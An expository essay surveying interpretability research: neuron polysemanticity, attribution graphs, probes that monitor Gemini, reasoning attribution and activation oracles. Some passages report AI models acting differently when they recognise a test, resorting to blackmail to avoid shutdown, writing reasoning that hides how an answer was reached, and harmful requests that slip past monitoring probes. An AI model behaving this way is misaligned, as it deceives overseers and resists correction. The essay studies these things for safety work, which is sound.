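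*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation, while superposition is one explanation for it. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that the observer doesn't have. A comment on that post gives the hypothetical example of a unit that becomes more active when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Someone who knew only about temperature would call the unit polysemantic, but it could be tracking entropy.

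In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the evidence from InceptionV1. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability services and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership (*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*).

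Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture for overloading its later layers, and weak tools for making those layers look even harder to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret.

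Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for each kind. If superposition were the main cause, a small network should save space by combining unrelated things, so a neuron might combine sports cars with spaniels as readily as with lorries.

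He also reinterprets the old examples. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. The car feature seemed to be spread across dog neurons, but he says the network was not storing a car there because no later neuron uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

The training data stayed the same, so the variety of the photographs alone cannot have made the last layer unreadable. It could still have contributed, since an overloaded layer might be hard to read only when it has a lot to represent. Training the old architecture on simpler images would help test this.

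*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that explanations of AlexNet, another early image classifier, were less complete and harder for people to understand when they were based on its neurons than when they were based on the directions in which its activations varied most. This shows that neurons are not always the best units to study, but it doesn't refute Cammarata, because AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1 and may have similar flaws.

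### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls "recursive generalization". As a neuron develops during training, it comes to respond to more things, and each addition can lead to another. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined a spelling pattern with an unrelated phrase, but "diy" connects the two.

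He reports the same pattern in InceptionV1. He retrained the original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find, which were expanding into neighbouring concepts. Under recursive generalization, the concepts that share a neuron should be related, or at least connected by a chain of related steps, whereas under superposition they could be almost any set that rarely interfere with one another.

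But people are good at finding relationships after the fact. Annotators of BERT found patterns in the top-activating sentences for random directions as often as for neurons such as 221. A better test would show raters unlabeled pairs of meanings, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons. If recursive generalization is right, raters should see many more connections in the same-neuron pairs.

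Cammarata contrasts older results on language models with new ones. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A project he started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He and his colleagues now treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, they estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

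The models, the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as interpretable all changed between 2023 and 2026. Cammarata says that the new figures depend on what counts as interpretable, especially for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to respond to some unrelated things, but on closer inspection it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

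### Predicting and removing neurons

A month later, Goodfire published more systematic measurements of one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model's neurons have identifiable effects and whether short descriptions predict their behaviour. These tests are harder to pass than an inspection of top-activating examples.

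In this model, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream, $g$ (the "gate") and $u$. Its activation is

$$h = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\,u,$$

and it adds $h$ times a fixed list of numbers, $w$, to the residual stream. The fraction is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $g$ is very negative. If $g = 4$, for example, then $u = 3$ gives an activation of about 11.8 and $u = -3$ gives about −11.8. If $g = -4$ and $u = 3$, the activation is only about −0.2. A neuron can therefore add strongly in the direction of $w$ or in the opposite direction, which is why Goodfire's researchers consider its two poles separately.

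The model is a mixture of experts. Most of its neurons belong to separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero at each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

This is good evidence that weak activations contribute little on average, but the average could hide much worse predictions on a few tokens. If the original loss were 2 per token, a 2.9% rise could come from slightly worse predictions on every token, or from the loss rising from 2 to 7.8 on one token in every hundred and staying the same on the rest.

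The researchers next traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output. They sorted each neuron's activations into groups, or modes, by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron that usually responds to Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, which a small sample could easily miss.

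AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used them to judge whether a neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model used them to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Inserting these predictions undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone in this way.
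- A language model used them to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test fairly easy. A vague description, such as "places in the United States", would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random ones. If a neuron seldom activates, the judge could also have high accuracy even though most of the passages it selects are wrong. Suppose the neuron activates on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both on passages that activate the neuron and on those that don't. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would find the right one 95% of the time but also select about 50 wrong ones, so only about 2% of the passages it selected would be right.

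The second and third tests are more impressive. To write text that activates a neuron unusually strongly, a language model needs a description that correctly identifies what activates the neuron, beyond the examples already collected. The token-by-token predictions also show that a description captures a good part of what the neuron contributes, but they cover only strong activations and leave more than a quarter of the recoverable damage unrepaired.

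### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron activates for two inputs that seem unrelated, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

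Because of cases like this, lists of top-activating examples can exaggerate polysemanticity. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or less of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to most other layers.

The 1% figure counts occasions on which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that contributes one concept in recipes and another in legal contracts might never be counted, so the figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The figure is still useful because someone explaining one prediction would seldom need to give a neuron two roles.

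### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire measured how many neurons matter in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of them were dense, meaning they had no separate experts. The test kept only the strongest activations at each token and measured how many a model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

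In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
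| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Both sides can therefore cite the same trend, because larger models are sparser in relative terms but an account of a single prediction has to cover more neurons. Even if people could read 97% of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model, about 8,600 would remain unread for each token. But these figures don't measure whether any neurons are readable, and a larger model may need more neurons because it uses more information.

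inneratom-ai also questions how sparse Goodfire's model is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit on loss. That is still a small minority, so the correction weakens the headline figure more than the conclusion.

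The router could make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends an expert only tokens from legal documents, the expert's neurons can't respond to recipes. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from an ordinary clustering algorithm. Neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router, so sorting the tokens accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for dense models and mixtures of experts, which suggests that routers are not the whole explanation.

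### Which texts the neurons saw

The title of testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, states a more basic objection. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate what a model will do in unexpected situations, so its results depend on which prompts and documents researchers used. The post asks what was in Goodfire's dataset and suggests several kinds of text that could be harder:

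- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- strings of random words
- tokens known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special importance
- jailbreaks and malicious requests

A neuron's description could be accurate on ordinary text but fail on any of these, just as truth probes worked on simple statements but failed on role-play. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A neuron that showed a model was about to conceal something would add much more than one that activates on the word "Colorado", which a reader can already see in the prompt.

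This objection concerns how far Goodfire's descriptions generalise to new inputs. Training on varied data could still have made the neurons more readable, as the diversity hypothesis would predict. None of the 2026 studies tested this by training otherwise identical language models on narrow and varied text. Modern language models differ from the early ones in architecture, size and data, and any of these could have contributed to the neurons' readability.

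### Readable neurons and an explained network

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes several sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote the CoinRun paper with Cammarata, thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. He estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

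Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function a person can describe. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that let one calculate how a network will behave. By that standard, its researchers have not fully explained a 16-neuron network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, even though they can describe what several of its neurons do.

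The main difficulty is working out how neurons combine. Suppose one neuron in a medical chatbot detects the name of a drug, another a high dose and a third a young patient, all perfectly. Knowing this isn't enough to predict whether the chatbot will warn the user. It might warn only when all three neurons are active, or the drug-name neuron might suppress the warning. Among 1,000 neurons, 499,500 pairs could interact, as could larger groups. Most pairs may not matter, but researchers have to find out which ones do.

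Small errors also accumulate across neurons. Goodfire's simulation test restores the effect of one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show how a model would perform if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, as formulas replaced most of the neurons in the modular-addition network.

Researchers have made some progress on combinations of neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact in a model's answer usually required changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. According to the same news summary, Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

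Readable neurons can be useful without a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. By comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning, an auditor could also find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning introduced.

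## Long documents, reasoning and agents in frontier models

Most of the experiments so far used prompts of a few words or sentences. People give frontier models, the most capable of their time, much longer inputs, such as all the code for a program and a request to fix a bug. The model may then write thousands of tokens of reasoning, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If it works as an agent, it also runs commands and searches the web, and the results become part of the input too. The final input depends on what the model did earlier and what its commands and searches returned, so nobody could have put it in a test set in advance.

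### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs give some of the most detailed explanations of how a commercial model handles a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used them to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and how it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the second graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

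Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build a graph:

1. Train a transcoder to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs. In their version, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs. The result is called a replacement model.
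3. Run the original model on one prompt and copy its attention patterns into the replacement model. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong, add an error term that makes up the difference.
4. Calculate how strongly each active latent affects the others, and remove the weakest parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the latents and other nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

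Fixing the attention patterns makes the fourth step simple. The total input to a latent $t$ is now a sum,

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier latent and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Tokens and error terms contribute in the same way. If a Texas latent has an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 2 to a "say Austin" latent, it contributes 6.

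The attention patterns and error terms come from one prompt, so the graph explains only that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a single point. On that prompt, the corrected replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original, because the error terms guarantee a match even if the transcoder is poor. The match is therefore no evidence for the explanation. The evidence comes from experiments on the original model, such as replacing Texas with California.

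Without the corrections, the replacement model is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a small 18-layer model on varied text, and the replacement's top prediction for the next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the success rate on a random sample of real requests could be quite different. Their published examples are all successes, and they say even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

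Several of the limits they name become more serious with richer inputs. One is that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to one token instead of another. Claude correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model had picked up the letter B from the correct option, but not how it knew which option was correct. This gap matters more in a long document, where finding the relevant passage can be most of the task. Anthropic researchers have since developed a way to add some of the missing information about attention.

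Unusual text is also hard to trace. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They don't find this surprising, because the transcoder was trained on more typical text.

The graphs also grow with the prompt. About 100 latents are active at each token, so a 10-token prompt has around 1,000 and a 100,000-token document would have around 10 million. Even short prompts can produce millions of connections. Removing the weakest often still leaves tens of thousands, and an experienced researcher needs one or two hours to get a general understanding of the graph.

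Comparing graphs doesn't easily lead to a general explanation either. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but each latent covered only some of the contexts. Latents also became more specific as the transcoder grew.

The labels on the latents can also mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in an update from Anthropic's interpretability team, describe two latents that both seemed to represent green. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent concerned numerical colour codes in software. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the latent that affected the answer from each of ten groups of similar-looking latents. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457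 from top-activating examples alone. Adding the words that each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to improved the score to 0.355.

According to Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results, several organisations have replicated the attribution-graph method. Some follow-up work still uses simple inputs. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, for example, tests short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B and makes no claims about long reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important computations in a safety audit, so failing to find a problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

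### A harmful request in a million tokens

Probes take much less compute than attribution graphs, and Google already uses them to monitor Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by placing a harmful request before, after or between collections of code. Harmless prompts made in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

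The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores +4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The attack alone averages +4. If 900,000 tokens of ordinary code surround it, the whole input averages about −0.999, almost the same as code alone.

An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but this may not be enough. Even if each attack token had 148 times the weight of a code token, the attack would supply less than 2% of the total.

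Another option is to use only the highest-scoring tokens. This finds the attack however long the prompt is, but a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance of containing at least one that did. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result, so one stray token has less influence.

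| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

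The selected probe was trained without any long prompts, yet it found 97% of the attacks. The model's activations must therefore still have contained information that distinguished the harmful request from the surrounding code, and the older probes lost this information when they combined the scores. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

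Even with the new design, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, about the same as the ordinary attention probe, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones, about 8%, though the margins of error were wide.

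The long prompts were also artificial, with the whole harmful request in one place. An attacker could spread a request over a long document so that no part looks harmful. A ten-token window would detect such a request only if the model had connected the parts and represented the result at some token.

### Explaining a chain of reasoning

To produce one token, a model runs once through all its layers, which researchers call a forward pass. Activation patching, ablation and attribution graphs usually explain one such pass. A model that reasons before it answers makes thousands. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ a chain of reasoning and $y$ the answer, then

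$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r).$$

When a model reasons in text before answering, explaining the forward pass that produces the answer covers only the last step of one chain of reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 95", the explanation may be that the model copied 95 from its own text. This would be accurate, but it would leave out how the model worked out the total and why it chose that approach.

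In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem for attribution, which scores how much each earlier token contributed to an answer. They gave Qwen-3 8B long texts in which it had to find several scattered facts. The model answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. When it answered directly, 26% of the tokens containing the necessary facts were in the top 10% of prompt tokens by attribution score, compared with only 9% when it reasoned first. The reasoning tokens had received more than 90% of the total score.

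To solve this, the researchers trace the answer back to the reasoning, and then the reasoning back to the prompt. Suppose 7% of the score goes directly to the prompt and 93% to the reasoning. If 30% of what shaped the reasoning came from the prompt, the second step raises the prompt's share from 7% to about 35%. Even one extra step improved the results.

Doing this token by token is slow. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that failed on photographs, can take more than ten hours to explain 5,000 generated tokens. Pan and colleagues save time by treating a group of tokens $S$ as one target. An attention head sends information $v_j$ from token $j$ to each later token $i$, with weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Its total contribution to the group is

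$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j = v_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij},$$

so the expensive part, $v_j$, has to be calculated only once. The whole method was over 130 times as fast as existing ones.

Other researchers are working on the same problem. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) also includes the influence of generated text on later text, but it traces whole sentences, and its graphs connect pieces of text rather than latents inside the model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs of latents for selected tokens in the reasoning and combines them by sentence, to help check whether the written reasoning matches what happens inside the model.

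A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude started from a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it, although the written steps looked like a calculation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a wrong answer to a mathematics problem that seemed to owe almost nothing to the reasoning in the prompt, because most of the attribution score went to the marker that begins every prompt. The paper interprets this as a built-in bias towards the wrong answer. That is possible, but models often direct spare attention to the first token, so the score could partly be an artifact of the method.

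Resampling measures how a sentence in the reasoning affects the answer, without examining the model's internals. A researcher removes the sentence, lets the model continue from that point many times, and compares the answers with those from continuations that keep the sentence. If 80 of 100 continuations reach a certain answer with the sentence and 30 of 100 reach it without, the sentence raises the probability of that answer by 50 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues used this approach in *Thought Anchors* (2025) and found that sentences in which a model planned or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter most.

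Sampling many continuations for each sentence in a chain of thought estimates the sentence's effect across many possible chains, which no explanation of a single forward pass can do. But it doesn't show how the model uses the sentence, and it can underestimate the sentence's effect if the model would have produced the same idea again anyway. It also takes a lot of compute, since 100 continuations for each of 200 sentences makes 20,000. With agents, the researcher also has to simulate the outside world, because real actions such as sending an email can't be undone between runs.

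### Why two laboratories changed direction

In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI and measures progress with practical tasks. It tries simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and turns to more complex ones only if those fail.

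Only some of the team's reasons concern the inputs. It says that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning. It adds that repeated sampling, conversations and tool use make the underlying algorithms much more complicated. Other obstacles would exist even with simple inputs. When researchers ablate a component, others may compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 did. SAEs still make substantial errors in reconstructing activations, with no sign that this will change.

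The remaining reasons are strategic. Newer models behave in ways that are more relevant to safety, so there is more to study. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It also takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI will arrive in two to five years, and prioritizes work that would be useful within that time. A team that expected the same technical difficulties but had 50 years might have chosen differently.

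The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, calculated from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. The tests had been a poor sample of the situations that mattered, because the model could tell them apart from real use. The DeepMind team acknowledges that in such experiments it is hard to rule out that the steering itself caused some of the bad behaviour.

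Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey describes a shift from explaining networks completely towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. This shift and DeepMind's decision both reflect deadlines as well as technical results, so neither is good evidence that varied inputs make networks impossible to explain.

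Some researchers think the change is a mistake. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability by practical tasks, they keep the methods that do best on those tasks and drop the ones that produce understanding. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but thinks most additional researchers would have more effect elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research programmes, each with its own goals and trade-offs.

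### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's December 2025 paper *Activation Oracles* describes language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. An oracle receives an activation in place of some words in its prompt, along with a question such as "Is the speaker lying?", and answers in ordinary language. Researchers can ask it about things that nobody anticipated, which they can't do with a probe because a probe detects only the property it was trained on.

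The oracle learns from examples with known answers, such as questions about the text that produced the activation. This makes training easy but validation harder. When a prompt mentions poison and an oracle correctly reports that the model is thinking about poison, the oracle may only have recovered the prompt from the activation and guessed from that. The same guess would be wrong if the model were thinking about something else.

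A better test uses information that isn't in the prompt. Researchers can fine-tune a model to hold a secret, give it an ordinary prompt, and ask the activation oracle about the secret. The oracles could recover some of this information, even though they had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. But the researchers had chosen the secrets, so they knew what to ask and could check the answers. If a model had developed a goal by itself, they would have no known answer to check against.

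An oracle, like a probe, is also limited by its training data. It may give a confident but wrong answer about an unfamiliar activation, and the fluent text gives no sign of the error. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes this criticism of newer translation tools, which it calls NLAs, arguing that they can invent the thoughts they are supposed to report and that users can't trace a statement to the part of the activation that led to it. Attribution graphs at least have error terms, which show where the explanation is missing.

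Even a correct translation may describe something that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Goel and colleagues found several similar-looking latents related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Strengthening one of them made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. The latents' connections suggested that the others concerned talking about desperation instead of acting on it. The translation "desperation" could be correct for both kinds. Researchers therefore need to change the activation on many kinds of prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation would predict.

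Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on such tools, but according to Lindsey's update, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Models built to be readable

Some researchers train models that are easier to explain instead of looking for better tools. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with almost all their weights set to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a given task and examined what was left.

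The remaining circuits were often small enough to follow connection by connection. The tasks were simple ones from computer code, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Greater sparsity made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have not shown that the approach works on long documents or for agents.

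The company Guide Labs has worked at a larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes its Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that fills in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Guide Labs built a list of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. A special module near the end of the model divides its internal state into a part for known concepts, $k$, a part for unlabelled ones, $u$, and a remainder, $r$. If $W_y$ is the list of weights for an output token $y$, that token's score is

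$$(k+u+r)\cdot W_y = k\cdot W_y + u\cdot W_y + r\cdot W_y.$$

The first term is a sum over the known concepts, so users can calculate exactly how much each one contributed. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs also trained a series of models over a 1,000-fold range of computation. The penalty for adding the concepts stayed roughly constant, and the larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These results are evidence against the idea that more capable models must be harder to interpret, though Guide Labs designed both the models and the measures of interpretability.

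The exact sum covers only the last step, because the module comes after the transformer's layers. The module can show that "medical advice" raised a word's score, but not how the layers identified the text as medical advice. It also can't prevent important information from going through the unlabelled part. In long reasoning, the sum applies to each token separately, so someone would still have to work out how thousands of these explanations fit together.
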